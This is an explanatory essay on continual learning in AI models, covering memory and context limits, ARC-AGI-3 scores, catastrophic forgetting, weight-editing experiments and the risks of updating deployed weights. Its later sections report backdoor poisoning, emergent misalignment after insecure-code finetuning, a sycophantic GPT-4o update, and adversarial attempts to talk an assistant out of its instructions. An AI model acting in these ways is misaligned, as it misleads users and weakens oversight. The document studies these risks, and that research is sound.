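Hassabis's remedy was to store information selectively and forget the rest. He said emotion may help people select what to store, because we remember emotional events better than neutral ones. He compared forgetting to garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. The system would compress and consolidate whatever remained. In the chip job, the agent might delete thousands of lines of simulator output, keep the cases that failed, and eventually replace those cases with a rule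 about when the counter goes wrong.

Nobody can be sure in the second week what will matter in the fifth. A brain has to forget some things anyway, but a computer can keep the raw record on disk and load it into the context window only when it is needed. So a machine probably needs to forget less than Hassabis's comparison with people suggests, provided its search is good enough to find the record.

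Existing products do some of this without changing any weights. Google's Personal Intelligence apparently puts a user's own data in Gemini's context window. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he would love foundation models to learn "out in the wild", and saw personalization as part of that. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming, have built-in procedures for saving memories and skills. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, the agents can choose within those procedures what to keep and reuse. That choice is a simple form of the value judgment Hassabis described, although people still set most of the rules for when and how to save.

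### Learning unfamiliar games

The best evidence that frozen models can learn comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that general knowledge would be of little help. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine things that the player has to discover. People can finish most of the games within a few minutes.

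The scoring rewards players who learn from few attempts. An AI system's score on a level is (h/a)², capped slightly above the human level, where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needs and a is the number the system needs. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels also count for more, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

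Part of the problem was memory. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, the official setup was discarding its reasoning after every action, so the model had to rely on what it had written in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning from one step to the next and summarizing old context instead of cutting it off. With these settings and the same weights, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

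ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to compare models fairly. It later decided to report both kinds of result. That seems sensible, because a buyer wants to know what the whole system can do, while a researcher may want to know how well the model performs using its own notes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the same difference in memory explains the two scores reported at Astra's launch. In the standard setup, where Astra chose which notes to carry forward, its score rose from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to a best of 62.7 percent at maximum, a little below the figure in press reports. With OpenAI's own memory settings, Astra reached 99.9 percent, and it scored at least 96.7 percent even at the lowest effort. It could evidently work out the games, but it lost much of its progress when it had to decide what to write down.

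Astra kept careful notes in a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, then added others as it discovered guards and moving patrols. It checked its model's predictions against what happened in the game.

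With OpenAI's settings, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. So within a single game, a frozen model can learn from less experience than a person needs. But the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Hassabis's complaint about brute force still applies to the cost of learning, though no longer to the number of attempts.

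ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 percent in November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup for its perfect score. That setup preserves the model's reasoning, while the standard one has the model rely on the notes it chooses to keep. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, about 30 points lower, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap is some evidence against Brockman's view that where memory sits is a detail, although both setups leave the weights unchanged.

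These results support Dario Amodei's view that learning in context can achieve a lot, but they provide little evidence about lasting skill. Each game is short, its rules never change, and a model can get a perfect score without remembering anything from earlier games. People who play 50 unfamiliar games usually get better at unfamiliar games, but ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a model does. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI.

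The rise from under 1 percent in March also came largely from new models with new weights. Developers trained their models further to make them learn better in context, and some of that training may have involved similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in tests on an earlier ARC benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colors although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games quite different from the public ones. Training on similar games also would not by itself reveal the rules of a new game.

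### Where long contexts fail

A model that can take in a million tokens will not necessarily use them well. Researchers call the decline in performance as the input grows "context rot". *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives evidence that failure to find the relevant passage is only part of the cause. The researchers tested five large language models (LLMs) on mathematics, question answering and programming. Even when a model could retrieve everything it needed, its performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew, at lengths well within those the makers advertised. Performance also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question.

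The model did better when the researchers told it to recite the relevant evidence before trying to solve the problem, which turned a long task into a short one. This fits Hassabis's argument for selective memory, since the model had the full record all along and still benefited from first picking out the part that mattered.

The losses vary a lot between models. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths became less accurate when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The most accurate at the longer length, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 95.5 to 90.5 percent, while three versions of Meta's Llama lost more than 25 percentage points each. Many models also invented answers more often about people or things that did not appear in the documents. Such mistakes could do more harm in a long job than a plain failure, because an agent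 that saves an invented fact in its notes may rely on it for weeks.

Both studies include older models, but newer ones have trouble too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) examined four flagship models on long searches for information. The models often gave up, or gave an uncertain and wrong answer, long before their context windows were full. The researchers then analyzed seven ways of keeping the context shorter. Forgetting can improve results, as Hassabis suggested, but in these searches it helped mainly because the models kept searching instead of stopping, not because they better remembered what they had already found.

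A separate memory system is one possible remedy if long contexts are unreliable. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 of these systems with models that simply had the history in a long context, and the long-context models remained highly competitive. Separate memory helped most when the current context lacked enough information or the task was hard. No kind of memory was best for every task. Retrieval worked well for factual questions. Stored procedures did better for carrying out tasks, but only when the earlier experience matched the structure of the new task.

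Finding a memory is also easier than acting on it. A user who mentioned a preferred airport three weeks ago might expect an agent to fill it in when booking a flight, without being told again. For *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks of roughly this kind, in which the agent has to choose a tool and supply the right details from long, interrupted conversations. They tested seven memory systems and judged all of them inadequate at using stored information. An ordinary memory test asks for a detail directly, but in these tasks the agent had to recognize that a past detail was relevant before it could search for it.

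### Whether agents with memory get better at a job

*MemoryArena* (2026) brings such tests closer to real work by linking tasks across several sessions, so that an agent needs what it stored earlier to finish later tasks. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, does this on a much larger scale. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks like the chip job, each with five assignments, in fields that include finance, law and healthcare. An agent must pass each assignment before starting the next. Passing requires meeting every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. The agents work through all 120 tasks in a fixed order with frozen weights, but can keep memories and skills from one task to the next.

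The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The best, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 42.2 percent of the assignments when it had one attempt at each. In a second run, an agent that failed an assignment was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. Opus 5 then passed 47.7 percent. The median improvement across the combinations was 5.3 percentage points, and one combination did worse.

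The second run resembles what Dwarkesh Patel wanted, which was to correct his AI tools and watch them improve. The gain looks small, but the feedback was deliberately vague, and a good employer would explain what was wrong in more detail. Some of the improvement could also have come from having a second try rather than from the feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 finished all five assignments in 23 tasks with feedback, compared with 8 without it, which is a stronger sign that agents can use criticism.

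The scores drop steeply towards the end of each task, but a failure ends the task, so even an agent with perfect memory would finish fewer tasks than it started. In the second run, Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 103 of the 120 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. An agent with a 75 percent chance of passing each assignment would finish all five about 24 percent of the time, and Opus 5 did so in 23 percent of tasks. Among the tasks still running, its pass rate was about 66 percent at the second assignment and 70 percent at the fifth, although the later checklists were longer. The tasks that lasted that long were probably the ones that suited it best, so these figures don't prove that it was learning, but they don't show that its memory was failing either.

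Results depended heavily on the harness, the program that manages an agent's memory and actions. The team ran six models with two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2 percent of assignments with Hermes-Agent and 16.8 percent with OpenClaw. Each model's weights were the same in both, so better software around a frozen model can produce gains that might be mistaken for a more capable model. Some of the difference, however, may come from how the two programs use tools rather than how they manage memory.

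All the models in the exam are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores may soon be out of date. The larger problem is that the scores measure how well an agent does the work, not how much it improves by doing it. Files and records from one assignment remain available in the next, so an agent can sometimes complete a task by rereading its earlier work. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests measuring the effect of experience from earlier tasks with a separate run in which the same agent's memory is reset before every task. Without that comparison, a score of 47.7 percent could come from an agent that learned a great deal over the 120 tasks or from one that was just as good on the first day.

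## Whether a released model can safely keep changing its weights

Demis Hassabis and Richard Sutton want experience to change a model's weights, not only its notes or context window. Changing the weights is easy, since all training does so, but it is difficult to avoid ruining what the model already knew.

### How new training destroys old abilities

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a times its first input plus b times its second. In an old task, the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and training has settled on a = 1 and b = 1. In a new task, the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, b has no effect on the error, so training changes only a, raising it to 3. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 3 + 1 = 4 on the old one. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new example alone never finds them because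 it doesn't change b.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and large language models still have it. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) finetuned (trained further) a three-billion-parameter model on algebra, then on counting and probability, geometry and intermediate algebra. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 63.0 to 7.6 percent, and its algebra score fell from 45.0 to 26.6 percent. Some losses of this sort may be reversible, though users would get wrong answers in the meantime. Hou and colleagues describe research in which part of the measured forgetting was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task.

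The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on both examples together leads to a = 3 and b = −1. However, the amount of material to rehearse grows as the model learns more, and people who finetune someone else's model seldom have its original training data. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, got around the missing data by having a frozen copy of the model write practice questions and answers on old subjects. They then taught a four-billion-parameter model a new classification task. Plain finetuning lowered its scores on four other tasks, which the rehearsal material did not cover, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. With rehearsal, those scores rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task equally well. This rehearsal was added to the new material. In a separate test, where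 rehearsal replaced some of the new examples, the gain on medical exam questions fell from 1.17 points to 0.49.

Hassabis worked on another classical remedy himself. He was one of the authors of a 2017 paper, led by James Kirkpatrick at DeepMind, that introduced elastic weight consolidation. This method adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

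Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly where Fᵢ is larger.

In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to the old task, so F is 1 for each. If λ is 1 and the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, the formula gives a = 2 and b = 1, which makes both answers wrong by 1. The formula treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering b can offset raising a. The method works better when the new task can use weights that matter little to the old one.

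### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from about 89 percent on an early task to about 77 percent on the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves.

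A new network has small random weights, so its units (the simple elements that compute its intermediate values) respond to many different features. Long training reduces this variety. Some units eventually output zero for every input, so they have no effect on the error and training can no longer adjust them. Others start to duplicate each other, and some weights grow so large that a normal training step barely changes their effect.

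Continual backpropagation periodically replaces a very small share of a network's units with new random ones. It replaces the units with the lowest scores, skipping any added too recently to judge. A unit's score is the typical size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not affect the network's output at first. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks.

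The method scores units on recent data, so it may discard one that the network will need again for an older task. This makes it a better remedy for lost plasticity than for forgetting. Sutton's optimism about it therefore seems premature, since an agent that works for years needs remedies for both problems, and those remedies conflict. Strongly restricting changes to every important weight protects old knowledge but leaves less of the network free to learn.

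### Changing fewer weights

One way to limit the damage is to write new knowledge in a few places that old knowledge seldom uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters a memory layer of a million slots, each holding a list of numbers that training can adjust. For each token, the layer makes four lookups, and each uses only the 32 slots that match best. When new text arrives, the training program scores every slot:

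score(i) = (share of lookups that use slot i) × log((B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that also use slot i. A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The program then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main test).

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. With ordinary finetuning of all the weights, its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 89 percent. With LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, it fell by 71 percent. With the sparse method it fell by only 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the method to models built without memory layers, which include nearly all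 existing models. Separate facts suit separate slots, but it is harder to imagine storing an engineer's feel for which test results look wrong in a few hundred slots. Lin and colleagues did not test skills of that kind.

Much of the damage can occur in words that the new text never uses. To choose its next token, a language model compares its internal state with an output embedding, a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. If developers train an English model on Korean text, most English tokens are never the right answer, so each training step makes them slightly less likely. These pushes are tiny but always go in the same direction. Han, Song and Park (2026) traced how Adam, a standard training algorithm, enlarges them in *A Deafening Silence*. Adam divides the average push on each weight by the push's typical size plus a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, so a steady push of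 10⁻⁷ becomes 10⁻⁷/(10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸), about 91 percent of a full step.

Their remedy is to raise ε for the output embeddings alone. At 10⁻⁴, the same push produces about a thousandth of a full step. In October 2026 they reported that freezing the affected embeddings removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting in five settings. Raising ε removed 39 to 68 percent in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters and no loss of new learning. It removed only 6 to 15 percent with English instruction data, because that text used the model's familiar vocabulary. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5 percent. The result is relevant to an agent that stays in one job, since months of chip designs and simulator logs would also leave out most of its vocabulary.

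### Learning from the model's own answers

What a model trains on matters as much as which weights are changed. In supervised finetuning, a model imitates answers from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to teach a three-billion-parameter model mathematics, science questions and tool use. When the two versions had learned a new task equally well, the one trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all its old abilities, while the other had lost many of them.

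The researchers found that they could predict forgetting from how far training moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave to answer y, and π(y) is the new probability. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the original model gives them 90 and 10 percent of the time. Training that moves the favorite to 99 percent produces a divergence of about 0.14. Training that moves the other answer to 99 percent produces about 3.8, though the model is no more correct. Reinforcement learning tends to make the smaller change, because it starts from what the model already says. Written answers may happen to require the larger one.

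A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 percent in language models. For the image task, the researchers also constructed the set of correct answers closest to the model's own, and supervised training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the benefit comes from staying close to the model's own answers, not from the reward. Liu and colleagues' results fit this. When they used reinforcement learning to teach their three-billion-parameter model three agent tasks in turn, its GSM8K score stayed at 63.0 percent, although those tasks were very different from the mathematics that had sharply lowered it.

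This is encouraging for Hassabis's plan to put reinforcement learning on top of a foundation model. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so it will not teach the model a fact it won't guess, such as a customer's new delivery address.

Self-distillation can train a model when there is a good example to learn from but no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its context window. The student answers, the teacher assigns its own probabilities to each step of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As its weights change, the model gradually learns to do without the example what it could at first do only with it.

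The method has limits with models that reason at length. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, still found broad losses after using it. It also had a side effect: a model that learned from medical answers began to mention a "reference solution" it had not been given, probably because its teacher model had been given one.

Chavan and colleagues' own remedy restricts the direction of each change. Mathematicians can split any weight matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix responds to them. If training proposes a change ΔW, the method applies only

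(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, V holds the strongest input directions and U the strongest output directions. The formula removes every part of the change that would touch them. The researchers protected 99 percent of the directions and let training use the remaining 1 percent. On science problems, ordinary finetuning cost models of all sizes 30 to 40 points on their earlier abilities. With the restriction, models with eight billion parameters or more stayed within about one point of where they started and did better on the new task as well. That is the best retention among these methods for whole skills, though the researchers chose the lessons and prepared the training data in advance.

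### Layers that learn at different speeds

Google researchers have tried to build continual learning into the network's design. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's models to people with amnesia and attributes the problem to the speeds at which the models' parts change. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every new token, the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training, and nothing operates at speeds in between.

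Their design, called Hope, adds a chain of layers that update at different rates. The fast layers adapt after a short stretch of text and soon overwrite what they learned. Slower ones change after longer stretches and keep their contents longer, so the chain may still hold something a fast layer has lost. The design imitates how the brain quickly stabilizes memories while awake, but not the replay during sleep that Hassabis has mentioned.

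The researchers gave models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked them to translate the languages into English. A standard model that read about one language and then the other did far worse than when it handled each separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost made up the loss. But the model learned both languages in one continuous stretch of reading, so the experiment does not show whether it would remember them after months of other work. The version of Hope without standard attention was also poor at exact lookup. When a text of 4,000 tokens contained several similar items, it found the right one 29 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a transformer.

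### Learning during use

In *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service", Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that comes closer to what Hassabis described. It connects a training program to a model that is already answering messages. The system records each conversation, and an automatic checker scores it. The training program stores recent conversations and uses each one several times to adjust a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights. It then loads the new adapter into the running model, which carries on with the next conversation.

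The researchers tested the system on 100 scenarios in which another model, acting as an attacker, tried to talk an assistant out of following its instructions. The attacker adapted as the assistant improved. An assistant with eight billion parameters passed 27.2 percent of the scenarios before training with a form of self-distillation and 75.2 percent afterwards. On groups of scenarios it had not yet encountered, it averaged 61.2 percent over the course of training. An assistant with frozen weights and earlier examples in its context window finished at 24.1 percent, slightly worse than with no examples.

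On its face, this supports Sutton against Greg Brockman, who thinks it is a detail whether memory is stored in the weights or in notes. But small models make poor use of long contexts, and a frontier model might have learned much more from the same examples. The experiment also relied on a checker, while in real work nobody scores most conversations, which is one of the main difficulties. The researchers measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind and did not report whether the assistant had become worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic.

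### A model that edits its own weights

All of these methods rely on a training algorithm. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model change its own weights without one. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, its graded answers to practice math problems and let it write programs to read and replace its weights. The model could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal states. The researchers blocked all training, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

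The model began by diagnosing its failures. In one session, 80 percent of its answers hit the length limit before finishing, but 96 percent of the finished ones were right. The model concluded that it reasoned well but failed to stop in time. It compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers, tried various edits, and dropped those that made its answers worse.

The main experiment had eight sessions. Before the model could submit an edit, the researchers' software tested it on reserved practice problems and showed the model the result. The model submitted edits in the first, second and eighth sessions and withdrew from the other five, three times because it had found no edit worth keeping. The researchers tested the submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each. The original model was right 57.2 percent of the time. The first edit added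 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance, the second added 4.0, and the third added 6.6, for a score of 63.8 percent.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Their statement that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions therefore makes the process sound more cumulative than it was. If the edit from session two had come last, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The experiment shows that the model can sometimes find a useful edit, but not that it can keep building on its own improvements.

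The researchers also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one weight matrix with strong random noise, after which it solved nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, identified the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices. The copy recovered to 33.0 percent on text problems, against 58.5 percent for the original, and would have reached 55.0 percent if the model had changed only the damaged matrix. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six sets of image problems, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent before the damage.

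Smaller models in the same family failed. The two-billion-parameter model made no edits because 90 percent of its programs crashed. The four-billion model added random noise, broke itself, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The nine-billion model also broke itself but submitted the result, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero. Each of them had just one complete session on its own weights, so the evidence that this ability appears with size is thin. Even so, only the largest model used its test results to decide what to do next.

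The successful edits were simple. The one from session eight added 0.5 to one kind of setting in all 48 layers that keep a running summary of the text. According to the model's explanation, this made old material fade faster. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, and accuracy rose by about as much. The model was already capable of solving most of these problems, and the edit let it finish more of them.

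Learning a new job is different because the model doesn't yet contain the information it needs. Adding the same number to 48 layers cannot store the history of a chip's bugs or a podcast host's taste in clips. To record a thousand new facts by hand, a model would have to identify which of its billions of weights should hold each one, and nothing in these sessions suggests that it can. Self-rewriting looks more like removing a bad habit than gaining experience, although removing bad habits also helps a model get better at a job.

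### Why companies still release frozen models

No frontier laboratory appears to change the weights of a released general-purpose model continuously as people use it. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described a language model as "trained once and frozen". Laboratories train later versions on some conversations, but they do this in batches and test each version before release. A few companies with narrower products update their models more often. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, said in September 2025 that it retrained its code-completion model using data on which suggestions users accepted, and released new versions throughout the day. This works partly because millions of people give the model the same quick, clear signal.

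A general chatbot has no such signal, and its users want different things. If they all share one set of weights, a lesson from one person changes everyone's answers. If a lawyer in Delhi teaches the model to write long, cautious replies, a programmer in Oslo will get them too.

Shared learning also threatens privacy. Language models can memorize training text and repeat it later, so one customer's plans might appear in another's answer. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, removing its influence from weights that millions of conversations have adjusted is much harder than deleting a file of notes. Sometimes the only sure method is to go back to an earlier version and train again without that person's data.

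Some people would also deliberately teach the model bad behavior. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Those documents were part of the pretraining data, but a model that learns from anyone who talks to it would be easier for attackers to reach.

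Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid most of this but would be expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so a million copies would need two million terabytes. Companies also save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which full copies would prevent.

LoRA adapters are a compromise that takes less storage. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 (a common size) adds two thin matrices with about 131,000 weights in total, less than 1 percent as many. All customers can share the large matrix and have an adapter each. The company can delete an adapter when its owner leaves, and a poisoned one harms only the customer who has it. But an adapter can store only a limited amount, and an ordinary one forgot a lot in Lin and colleagues' test. It also learns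 only from its owner's conversations, so it misses anything it could have learned from the millions of others.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before a release, a company and sometimes outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Their results apply to the weights they tested. If the weights change every hour, people may soon be using a model that nobody has tested, and with separate adapters there may be a million such models.

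Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, the finetuned model gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was.

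Milder cases are probably more common. The invented reference solutions that Chavan and colleagues found came from training on harmless medical data. Ordinary finetuning on the same data sharply shortened the model's reasoning while improving its answers to medical questions. Hou and colleagues describe a test in which training models on a series of new tasks weakened both their safety training and their general abilities. A company that measured only performance on the new task would have seen steady progress in all these cases.

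In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had drawn partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's standard tests and early trials with users had looked good, though some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. The company began restoring the old version three days after the release. People had reviewed this single update before it went out, whereas a continuously learning model would make many such updates with less attention to each.

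The obvious answer is repeated testing. Fan and colleagues want every new version a model makes of itself to go through safety and performance tests, and a person to confirm it before anyone uses it. Their method makes edits easier to check because each one is a short program that a person can read, unlike a million small adjustments by a training algorithm. Even a readable edit can have unexpected effects, though, and the gains they report from the model's edits to itself are all in mathematics.

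The tests also have to measure more than average accuracy. Cho and colleagues found that after one update, average accuracy on four old tasks rose by only 0.05 points. The model had started to get 3.56 percent of the questions wrong that it used to get right, and to get another 3.61 percent right that it used to get wrong. They recommend tracking whether each correct answer stays correct. This is essential for safety, because a new refusal of one dangerous request does not make up for agreeing to another.

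Tests can still miss serious faults, and frequent updates create more chances for this to happen. If each update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, a model that updated daily would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one such fault within 100 days. Shenfeld and colleagues' divergence measure could provide a quick check between full tests, since it requires no old data. It predicts the loss of ordinary skills, but nobody has shown that it predicts dangerous behavior. Chavan and colleagues found that penalizing divergence during finetuning did not reliably prevent forgetting, so a company that noticed the drift might not know how to stop it.

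That leaves rollback, which means keeping earlier versions and returning to one when something goes wrong. It is simple and reliable as long as somebody notices the fault. But the model also loses everything useful it has learned since the last good version, which is a serious loss if it has spent months in a job. Rollback also doesn't undo the emails the agent has already sent or the changes it has already made to code.

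## Whether uneven performance shows that something is missing

Even a model whose weights never change can answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, or solve a hard problem and then miss an easy one. Demis Hassabis thinks this counts against calling today's systems generally intelligent. "A true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness", he said in New Delhi, according to The Tribune. Dario Amodei's account of training suggests a more ordinary explanation, that models are weak at tasks on which they have had too little training.

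### Fields, wordings and repeated attempts

The word "consistency" covers several things. A model may be better at mathematics than at graphic design, solve a problem in one wording but fail it in another, or get different results when given exactly the same task twice. Developers could fix any one of these without fixing the others. A pocket calculator, for example, gives the same answer every time but can do almost nothing except arithmetic.

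Variation between attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each independent attempt at a task. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which researchers call pass@8, is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 1. The chance of succeeding in all eight, called pass^8, is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Pass@8 matters to a mathematician who can check every answer and needs only one good proof, while pass^8 matters to a company whose agent gets the same refund request from eight customers and has to handle every one correctly.

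The average success rate doesn't determine pass@8 or pass^8. If a model always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 90 percent, because repeated attempts give the same results. That model is easier to work with, since its owner can find out which tasks to give to someone else.

Figures that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench show both patterns. In this test, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If its failures had been pure chance, it would have solved about 96 percent within four attempts, so most of the tasks it failed were probably beyond it. Astra solved 88.0 percent in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, so inconsistency was a bigger problem for it than inability. If its attempts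 were independent, it would solve between 60 and 88 percent of the tasks on all four attempts.

### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, popularized the image of jaggedness. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent better. The researchers also designed a task that looked similar but that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84 percent of those without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it. The consultants using GPT-4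 trusted it on this task because they could not tell that the task was beyond its abilities.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though the strongest lost very little. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five and got 185 instead of the correct total of 190.

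The researchers took this as evidence that models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The result was real, but it doesn't require that conclusion. Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so a model that has learned from thousands of such problems has some grounds for using the five, and a child might do the same. The kiwi problem is also now so well known that a newer model's success with it would prove little.

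### Five attempts and five wordings

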